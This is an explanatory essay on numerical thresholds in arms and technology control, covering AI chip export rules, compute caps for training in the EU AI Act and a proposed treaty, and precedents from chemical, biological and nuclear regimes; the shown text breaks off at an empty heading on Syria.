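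A limit on computing can become outdated as the market moves to faster computers. Officials can fix this by raising the number, but they must change it everywhere it appears. American rules once exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress of certain sales. From 1998 the controls covered only faster machines, so the exemption applied to nothing, but officials repeatedly overlooked it and removed it only in 2006.

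Some experts whom GAO consulted wanted to avoid such delays by tying the limit to a place on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so that it would rise automatically. The limit would then keep pace with advances in computing, but a machine that drops down the ranking because others got faster remains just as useful for designing a warhead. Raising the limit by hand also releases computers that are no less capable than before.

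A formula can also stop measuring what matters, and changing the threshold does not fix that. This happened to CTP when cheap chips became fast at handling short numbers and laboratories learned to build clusters. As a result, machines with the same score did very different amounts of useful work. At a meeting in December 1997, government and industry experts found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. They expected the gap to widen and advised officials to review any such measure every two years. The government still used CTP for computers until 2006, more than a decade after a study it had commissioned judged MTOPS a poor basis for export controls.

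APP has lasted even longer. The Hong Kong list still has the weights of 0.9 and 0.3, the exclusion of networked machines and the restriction to numbers of at least 64 bits. That restriction made sense when the main concern was nuclear simulation, which needs precise arithmetic, but AI developers mostly train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Under APP, a chip that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it is, and a data centre that links thousands of chips through an ordinary network does not count as one computer.

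CTP would have given such a chip a very high score, because it counted a 16-bit operation as half of a 64-bit one. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped short numbers from the formula, saying that counting them complicated the calculation "with no offsetting benefit to national security". That was reasonable for the computers of the time, but since October 2022 the United States has had to control AI chips separately, using other measures.

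## Limits on AI chips and training runs

In October 2022 the United States added separate limits for AI chips to its older limits for computers. The European Union has since adopted a threshold for the computation used to train a model, and a group of researchers has drafted a treaty that would ban training above a lower threshold.

### The 2022 limits and the chips made to fit under them

Under the 2022 rule, a company needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on.

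The data test targeted clusters, which had made the earlier computer controls ineffective. Developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must continually share results. Officials could reasonably expect a chip with slow links to be much less useful for such training.

Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400, left the processing unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800, which complied with the rule. It then slowed the links of its much faster H100 to make the H800, which also complied.

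A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that it had learned of chips outside the limits with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. Slower links had evidently made little difference to training. The bureau dropped the data transfer test, although it told one commenter in the same document that it had kept the test.

### Performance per square millimetre

With only a processing limit left, a manufacturer could have designed smaller chips that each stayed under it, and buyers could have bought more of them. The bureau therefore added a limit on performance density. It also tidied up the processing score, which it now calls total processing performance (TPP):

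TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add operations a second, in trillions) × (length of the numbers in bits)

performance density = TPP ÷ (chip area in square millimetres)

The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the number of bits. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest score counts. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits. Like the old MTOPS formula, TPP counts operations on the short numbers that AI developers use. The area includes only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors.

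| Class | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Under the 2023 rule, officials would by default refuse a licence to send upper-class chips to China. A company could send lower-class chips if it notified the bureau, which had 25 days to object. Chips below 4,800 TPP were exempt if they were not designed or marketed for data centres, an exemption that covered most gaming hardware.

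Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, and its processor measures 814 square millimetres. This gives

TPP = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The H200's TPP is therefore more than three times the upper limit. If Nvidia cut the design into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4 and the chips would still be in the upper class. If Nvidia cut it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583 and avoid the density test, which starts at 1,600. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

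Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, complied in another way. It had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. At that TPP, a chip has to cover more than 740 square millimetres to stay below a density of 3.2. Nvidia used a processor as large as the H200's and limited it to about 15 percent of that chip's performance, which gave a density of 2.9.

But the H20 kept its fast memory. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a model. The H20 was therefore fairly good for running models, even though it was weak for training them. The Trump administration halted its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

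### Approved sales and rented chips

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to JD Supra. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the details. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now judge applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

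Officials seem to have set the new limit to fit existing products, as they did with popular servers in 2002. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Introl's speed figure for the AMD chip gives a TPP of 1,300 × 16 = 20,800, or 99 percent of the limit.

The rule also limits quantity, which the earlier chip thresholds did not. A company may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, so the government no longer relies only on the manufacturer's figures.

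Few of these chips seem to have reached China. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

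A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country without importing any. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exemption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is about 758 H200s, at 15,832 TPP each. Data centres already above this threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

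The new threshold adds up all the chips in a facility. Neither the 2023 chip limits nor the older computer controls did this for networked machines. Data centres count together if their operators have networked them to work as one, but otherwise they seem to count separately, so a company might still rent 700 H200s in each of several places. The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that chips sent there will end up in China. American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule also formally repeals most of a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor never enforced.

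### Counting the computation in a training run

Chip limits apply to hardware, whatever its owner does with it. A limit on training compute applies to a particular use, and its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens in the training data)

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer knows the parameter and token counts before the run starts.

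The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example would fall below this threshold.

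*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. Runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted.

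The draft would allow people to keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could make these models more capable through post-training (further training after the main run), so the draft bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

### How the treaty's drafters chose their numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits training compute. The institute would have preferred to limit what an AI system can do, but developers can measure that only after training, when it may be too late. Training compute is a rough substitute that inspectors can check beforehand.

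Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence or an AI system that can do AI research by itself. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that relate training compute to how well a model predicts text. These laws don't predict which tasks the model will be able to do, and they hold only while the algorithms and data quality stay the same.

The drafters therefore chose a cautious figure, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. They set the cap slightly below the compute used to train some models that were near the leading edge in 2025, though they did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. The drafters set the monitoring threshold high enough that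 hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

The proposed treaty's thresholds rest on two openly stated assumptions that could prove wrong. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the ban, is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins. The second is that 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, would be too little even for someone who had secretly developed better algorithms afterwards.

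The case for caution supports a low cap, but it does not favour 10²⁴ over 10²³. The IAEA's significant quantity had a similar weakness because it rested partly on cost and judgement. But the physics of a bomb limited the plausible range to a few kilograms, whereas the range for training compute covers several powers of ten. The drafters say they are not tied to their figures and expect negotiators to revisit them.

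### A cap that loosens every year

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year. If that continued, then after two years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit models as capable as those that needed

10²⁴ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

at the start. The cap would be the same number but a much weaker limit.

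DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, almost two years ago. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, a developer could now match R1 with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the amount that the treaty would allow.

The threefold rate is probably too low. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that more recent data seem to show a "much faster" fall, but it gives no figure. The table shows how much the rate matters. Each entry is the computation a model would have needed at the start to match the capability of one trained at the cap later. The fivefold and tenfold rates are illustrations.

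| Yearly fall | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 5-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |

Falling prices differ from falling computation requirements, though people often quote them as if they measured the same thing. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold in a year while the price of each operation falls by 30 percent. The cost of training to that level then falls by a factor of 3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 4.3. Only the threefold fall in computation weakens a cap in FLOP, because the cap limits the number of operations regardless of their price. The price of using a model is an even less direct measure of that fall, since it also depends on competition and on how efficiently a company serves its customers.

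American officials kept raising their old limits on computer speed, but a cap on training compute has to fall over time to hold capability constant. At the threefold annual rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ within two years. Lowering a cap is politically harder than raising one, because it bans work that people have been doing legally.

Monitoring would have to tighten as well. The draft prohibits keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. After two years at the threefold rate, an equally strict limit would be fewer than two chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. This is one reason their treaty would also restrict research on algorithms. They acknowledge that progress can also come in jumps, and cite an estimate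 that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

### Computation after training

A training cap counts only the operations used to train a model. Developers can also improve results by using more computation during inference, when someone runs the model. The model can reason longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. Scher and colleagues point to OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models as an early sign that progress may depend less on large training runs. Two models with the same training compute can therefore perform very differently, and a model below the cap may be more capable than one above it.

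Inference can also add up to a great deal of computation. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. Suppose a laboratory runs 5,000 copies of a model with 100 billion parameters and each copy produces 100 tokens a second. Together they use

5,000 × 100 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months. None of this counts towards the cap, although 5,000 copies doing research is close to what Hendrycks described as a destabilising project.

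Training and use are also hard to separate. A developer can have a model write millions of solutions, discard the wrong ones and train the next model on the rest. The preamble to the European law counts generating such synthetic data as part of training. The institute concedes that technical ambiguities in counting FLOP remain.

Scher and colleagues accept that a training cap would not be enough once someone has trained a dangerous model. It would also not be enough once a model can do much of the work of AI development, because that model could find more efficient algorithms to make up for limits on hardware. States would then have to control inference too, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Limits on chips would work better than a training cap in these cases, since both training and inference need chips.

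### What a large run looks like from outside

The best argument for a training threshold is that other states can detect a large run in advance. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues would trace these chips through sales records, intelligence, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Counting chips and measuring power also reveal less about a laboratory's work than the detailed records that worry Daley.

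Larger training runs are easier to detect. The institute compares 100,000 chips working on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 1,000 chips working on one of 10²⁴. If the chips are H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, either run takes about 29 days. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment might double that. The larger cluster would need about 140 megawatts, which requires a substantial power connection and large buildings. The smaller one would need 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building might use.

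The drafters knew that higher thresholds are easier to monitor but gave this little weight. They admitted that inspectors probably could not reliably find a cluster of 16 H100s. They calculated that it would take such a cluster 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. This assumes 16-bit numbers and chips always running at peak speed, so a real run at that precision would take longer. But the same cluster could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week at peak speed, or 18 days at 40 percent of peak. A developer could therefore do many undeclared runs of that size without much risk of discovery.

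Large clusters are easy to find but could break the rule quickly. At the same 40 percent utilisation, a data centre with 100,000 H100s performs 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues borrow the nuclear term "breakout time" and acknowledge that it might be too short for other states to respond if the chips stay in place. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI models, and relies on inspectors with continuous physical access to check what the chips are doing.

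## Exact wording, general wording and the power to revise

The old limits on computer speed were exact, and officials had to keep changing them. A cap on training compute would also need frequent revision. The general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention contains no numbers, and it covered the novichok nerve agents long before any schedule did. This suggests that general rules outlast exact ones. Justin Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tested the idea with two historical cases and an experiment on lawyers.

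### Vague rules and general rules

Political scientists have usually assumed that imprecise rules are easier to evade. Canfil argues that this conflates vagueness with generality. A vague rule has an unclear boundary. If a park bans "large" vehicles, the park keeper and a van driver can reasonably disagree about whether the van is allowed. A general rule covers a broad category, and its boundary may be quite clear. Canfil borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a park that bans all vehicles. If the park had banned only horse-drawn carriages in 1885, the rule would not have covered cars once they were invented. But most people would agree that a ban on "vehicles" covered cars, even if the people who wrote it had never seen one.

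In international law, states may generally do whatever no rule forbids, so a state with a new weapon wants to show that the weapon falls outside existing bans. Vague wording helps, because the ban can plausibly be read either way. General wording makes this harder, because the state has to explain why its weapon doesn't belong to the banned category. Canfil therefore expects lawyers to settle on the stricter reading of a general rule, even when their client would prefer the looser one.

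A phrase can be both general and vague. "Militarily useful computer" is general because it covers every kind of computer, and vague because nobody knows how useful a computer must be to qualify.

### An experiment on 450 lawyers and law students

Canfil recruited most of his participants through national security law societies at five American law schools. They came from 62 countries. About 41 percent had practised law, and 60 percent were still students. He ran the experiment as a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes, and the median participant spent more than two hours on a legal brief of about 600 words.

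The scenario was set in 2039. A treaty lets each country operate up to 1,000 "restricted" satellites, and one country has already reached its limit. It has now invented a new satellite, and the participant has to advise whether the satellite counts as restricted. Canfil varied three things, which made 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, and assigned each participant to one at random:

- **The treaty's wording.** The exact text referred, for example, to satellites orbiting a "planetary barycenter" (a planet's centre of mass). The imprecise text said "gravitational centerpoint".
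- **The satellite.** The ordinary one differed only slightly from earlier models. The novel one followed a path that never quite repeats, shaped by the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon.
- **The client.** Some participants advised a neutral registration office. Others advised the government that had invented the satellite and considered it a top national priority.

Participants said whether the satellite was restricted and how confident they were. Canfil combined the answers into a seven-point scale, which runs from −3 (certainly permitted) to 3 (certainly restricted). Canfil, in *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility*, gives the estimates from which these averages follow:

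| Treaty text | Satellite | Neutral client | Government client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Ordinary | 2.19 | 1.94 |
| Exact | Novel | −2.04 | −2.30 |
| Imprecise | Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Imprecise | Novel | 1.14 | 0.88 |

Under the exact text, the novel orbit turned a confident "restricted" into a fairly confident "permitted", a fall of 4.2 points. Under the imprecise text, the score rose by 0.6. The difference between these two changes is the effect of about −4.8 that Canfil reports:

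(−2.04 − 2.19) − (1.14 − 0.56) = −4.81

Changing a few words had a very large effect. The results also help to explain why some experts favour exact rules, since the exact text produced the strictest readings of all as long as the technology was familiar. A report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2022) summarises research that found narrow, clearly defined weapons bans are more likely to be effective.

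The client made little difference to the scores. Participants who advised the government scored 0.26 points lower on average than those who advised the neutral office, which could easily be chance, although the data are also consistent with a gap of up to 0.6. Their reasons differed more: advisers to the neutral office relied on the plain meaning of the treaty, while the government's advisers warned about its credibility. One wrote that other countries "will still likely view XNS [the satellite] as restricted".

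General wording moved the average score in the strict direction and kept it there, but individuals still disagreed widely, so the evidence that it brings lawyers to agree is weaker than the averages suggest. Among the 239 people who read the imprecise text, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points around the model's predictions, compared with 1.9 for all participants. Those who read the exact text must therefore have agreed with one another more closely. On a scale from −3 to 3, an average below 1 with this much spread means that at least a sixth of the imprecise text's readers leaned towards "permitted".

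Some of that disagreement may have come from vagueness, because two provisions of Canfil's imprecise text were general and two were vague. He meant this mix as a harder test, reasoning that if the average still moved towards the strict reading, generality must have outweighed vagueness. But no group read a text that was only vague or only general, so the experiment cannot measure either effect separately. The claim that vagueness invites dispute rests mainly on earlier research.

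The contest also couldn't reproduce the pressures on government lawyers. Participants could lose a prize, but no minister could replace them with a lawyer more willing to give the desired answer. Canfil acknowledges that some governments ask lawyers only to justify decisions already made, and that others may not consult them at all.

### Tear gas in Vietnam

Canfil's historical example of a general rule that held is the Geneva Protocol, a treaty of barely a page that countries signed in June 1925. It had 146 parties by April 2025, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025). It bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices", but does not mention tear gas.

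In March 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used new riot control agents in combat. These included CS, which was much stronger than older tear gases, and DM, which causes nausea and can kill. The United States had signed the protocol but never ratified it. According to NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Hungary argued at the United Nations in 1966 that the protocol prohibited such agents, and the United States replied that it did not apply to nontoxic gases.

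In Canfil's account, the strict reading of the general wording eventually prevailed. American officials concluded in August 1969 that the balance of opinion probably favoured the strict reading. The United States had persuaded only two allies, Australia and Portugal, to support its position openly. That December the UN General Assembly endorsed the strict reading by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. In 1975 President Ford renounced most uses of tear gas in war, and the United States ratified the protocol.

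Other governments agreed less than this implies. In February 1970, according to FAS, the British foreign secretary told Parliament that CS, unlike older tear gases, was not harmful to people and was therefore not covered by the protocol. Britain thus accepted the general category but exempted a newer gas from it, which general wording is supposed to prevent. Japan's foreign minister also held that the protocol did not prohibit riot control agents, and Japan ratified it that May.

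The United States did not concede the legal point either. When President Nixon sent the protocol to the Senate in August 1970, his administration maintained that it did not prohibit riot control agents or herbicides. Elliot Richardson (1974), a former member of Nixon's cabinet, told the Senate that this question had held up ratification. Fred Iklé, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed the solution in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*. He told President Ford that the Senate would probably consent if Ford made a "broad though not exclusive" renunciation as a matter of national policy. Ford issued the renunciation in an executive order in April 1975, as the US State Department's *Editorial Note* records.

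The protocol's wording made American use of tear gas politically damaging for a decade, and it probably changed what American soldiers were allowed to do. That supports half of Canfil's theory. But states settled the legal question only in the 1990s, when the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly banned riot control agents as a method of warfare.

### Does novichok support the theory?

The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion already prohibited the use of novichoks as weapons at the time of the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, as Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) point out in *Updating the CWC*. Canfil, who uses the convention as his example of failure, is wrong to write that it lists all banned substances individually, so that other states could not accuse Russia of a violation after the poisoning.

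Britain also acted without waiting for a new list. Nine days after the attack, its ambassador, Wilson, said in *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 87th Executive Council session* that it was highly likely that Russia was "implicated in chemical weapons use". He added that Russia had failed for many years to declare its programmes. Russia denied making or using novichoks, but did not argue that the convention allowed them.

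The corrected case supports the theory better than Canfil's version, because the general clause applied immediately, while updating the lists took more than two years. But the clause could not establish the facts. After the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, Britain and 44 other states used the convention's procedure to put formal questions to Russia. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, writes that Russia answered with a long compilation of documents that did not address their concerns.

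A list can itself be more or less general. The Western proposal to list novichoks covered two broad families of them. One part of the molecule could take any of 880 forms, another part the same 880, and a third part 386,760. Kelle's estimate is therefore

880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹ possible chemicals

even without counting ring-shaped variants. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven. Critics, including Russia, objected that the broad version might include chemicals with fairly low toxicity.

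But one of the new entries, which came from Russia's proposal, names a single chemical. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz urged states to list the whole family around it, along with a related family that no entry covered. Four months later someone poisoned Navalny with an agent that combined features of that chemical and one of the broad families. That description fits the related family that no entry covered.

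Broad entries can be hard to apply. A chemist can tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to a listed family, but Kelle notes that the many officials who are not chemists may struggle to do so. They would need software, and states would first have to agree on how to test and approve it.

### Two bans without numbers

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, relies entirely on a general clause. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It has no lists, thresholds or inspectors.

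From 1995 to 2001, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to negotiate a protocol with inspections. Their mandate allowed them to consider definitions, lists of agents and threshold quantities. Russia wanted all of these, arguing that a verification system needed objective criteria. Western governments feared that definitions would narrow the ban, and that a threshold would imply that smaller amounts were acceptable for any purpose.

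A quantity is also less informative when the material can grow. If bacteria double every half hour, a milligram becomes a kilogram after 20 doublings, or ten hours, given enough nutrients. An inspector who found a harmless amount in the morning could not tell how much there would be by evening. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft protocol, mainly because it thought inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

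The general clause has worked well as law. The parties have repeatedly confirmed at review conferences that it covers new developments in biology, and they have never had to amend it. But it failed badly to control behaviour. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the convention, ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" without defining an explosion or setting a threshold like the 150 kilotons of the 1974 treaty. During the talks, nuclear-weapon states wanted to permit very small explosions, but their preferred limits ranged from the equivalent of about 2 kilograms of TNT to hundreds of tonnes. They eventually agreed to permit none, a standard known as "zero yield".

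The disagreement then shifted from the numerical limit to the meaning of the treaty's wording. The United States holds that the treaty forbids any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. This reading allows "subcritical" experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting such a reaction. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. American officials have raised similar concerns about China.

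In Canfil's terms, "explosion" is general enough to cover any bomb design but vague when the yield is very small. Outsiders have little chance of determining with instruments whether a tiny test was an explosion, because a yield equal to 2 kilograms of TNT is 500,000 times smaller than one kiloton. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it enters into force, which has not happened.

### How the chemical convention changes its lists

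An exact rule can last if the parties can revise it. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a difficult procedure for amending most of the treaty and an easier one for technical changes to its annexes.

Under the hard procedure, a third of the parties must support holding a special conference. At the conference, a majority of all parties must vote for the amendment and none may vote against it. Every state that voted in favour must also ratify the amendment before it takes effect. With 193 parties, that means at least 97 ratifications.

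All changes to the schedules go through the easier procedure, which needs no ratification. The table compares that procedure's deadlines with the dates of the Western proposal on novichoks, as given by Kelle and the OPCW (2019).

| Step | Deadline | Novichok proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A party submits a proposal | – | 16 October 2018 |
| The OPCW's director-general evaluates it | 60 days after receiving it | Mid-December 2018 |
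| The Executive Council recommends adoption or rejection | 90 days after receiving it | 14 January 2019 |
| Any party may object to the recommendation | 90 days | Russia objected on 9 April 2019 |
| If a party objects, the conference of all parties decides | Its next session | 27 November 2019 |
| The director-general notifies the parties | None | 10 December 2019 |
| The change takes effect | 180 days | 7 June 2020 |

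If nobody objects, the Council's 90 days, the 90 days for objections and the final 180 add up to about a year. The novichok proposal took 600 days, so Russia's objection added about eight months.

Russia could delay the change but not veto it, because the conference can decide such matters by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. Russia had also submitted its own package of five proposals, which the Council voted to reject, largely because one did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to the rejection, which sent Russia's package to the conference too. Russia then dropped the disputed proposal, which made consensus possible.

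The two procedures suit the two kinds of wording. Article II, which contains the general purpose criterion, is very hard to change but rarely needs changing. The schedules go out of date, but states can update them without any parliament's approval.

### Regimes that need everyone's consent

The MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement change their lists by consensus and have no equivalent of the two-thirds vote. Any member can therefore block a change for any reason, as happened to the American proposal on slow drones.

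Russia belongs to both regimes, so the other members need its consent to tighten common lists of goods that many of them refuse to sell to it. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the members have agreed on some routine updates but have struggled to add new technologies. In September 2024 the United States stopped waiting for agreement and introduced its own controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. It waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries that adopted equivalent controls. The European Union added similar items to its own list in 2025.

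This approach is faster, and Russia cannot block it. But the new controls are matching national rules, and any government can loosen its own without consulting the others. Under consensus, by contrast, an old threshold stays in place whether or not it still makes sense. That has done little harm to the MTCR's 300-kilometre threshold, because distances do not change, but it is a much worse arrangement for a limit on computing.

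### The European compute threshold

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by itself, through a delegated act. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. A single government cannot block the change, because the Council can object only by qualified majority.

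The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. If better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation, the threshold should fall, but if cheaper hardware lets many more companies cross it with unremarkable models, there is a case for raising it. The Commission therefore has to decide whether the threshold should track a fixed level of danger or the industry's most advanced models.

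Under a broader rule, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It considers factors such as benchmark results and how many people and businesses use the model. As in the chemical convention, a developer cannot be sure of escaping the rules by staying just under the number. Combining a number with a broader rule is easier in the EU, though, because one institution can apply the broader rule to companies under its jurisdiction. No institution has such authority over both the United States and China.

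### Why the significant quantity has stayed the same

Thresholds can stay fixed even without legal obstacles to revising them. The IAEA's SQ values have not changed since the 1970s, although no treaty contains them and the agency could update them without asking states to amend or ratify anything.

One reason, as Moore explained, is the cost of extra inspections. Member states approve the agency's budget, and many of them also run the plants that would be inspected more often. Because these governments control the funds for applying the number, they do not need a formal veto over it.

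The pressure to revise a threshold usually comes from the people it inconveniences. When the MTOPS limit began to catch ordinary computers, manufacturers demanded a higher one. A threshold that is too loose produces no such complaints, and most people notice the risk it creates only after someone has exploited it. States extended the chemical schedules only after a poisoning. No state is known to have built a bomb from a diversion of less than one SQ, so the agency has never faced a comparable shock.

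## Thresholds that trigger force

Crossing most of the thresholds described so far leads to a declaration, an inspection or a licence application, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), crossing a threshold would lead to sabotage or open attack.

Earlier in 2026, a false alarm nearly led the US military to use force. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report written with the help of AI had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons components. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, aircraft had already taken off when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

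### How sure a state has to be

Suppose a state thinks there is a probability p that a rival has crossed a line. Ignoring a real crossing would cost it L, acting on a false alarm would cost it F, and acting on a real crossing would prevent a share s of the loss. Acting is worthwhile if

p × s × L > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + s × L)

The table uses invented costs and assumes that an inspection that finds a real crossing leads to a remedy.

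| Response | F | L | s | Probability needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 percent |
| Attack that ends the project | 50 | 100 | 1 | 33 percent |
| Attack that only delays it | 50 | 100 | 0.1 | 83 percent |

Suppose a rival has 50 large data centres and one of them has crossed the threshold. Intelligence analysts flag a violating site 90 percent of the time and a compliant one 5 percent of the time. On average they flag 0.9 violating sites and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 compliant ones, so a flagged site has a 27 percent chance of being in violation. That is ample reason to inspect the site, but it is too low to justify an attack by the table's figures.

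The formula also implies that a government will attack on weaker evidence the more it fears missing a real crossing. This is worrying for MAIM, whose defenders think a state could lose its independence to a rival's superintelligence. If L is 1,000 instead of 100, an attack that would end the project becomes worthwhile at a probability of 5 percent.

The IAEA's Board can report a state because inspectors cannot rule out a diversion, but international law sets a higher bar for using force. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments that claim a right to strike earlier usually argue that an attack is imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and they expect norms to adapt as officials come to understand the danger.

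### Chemical weapons in Syria

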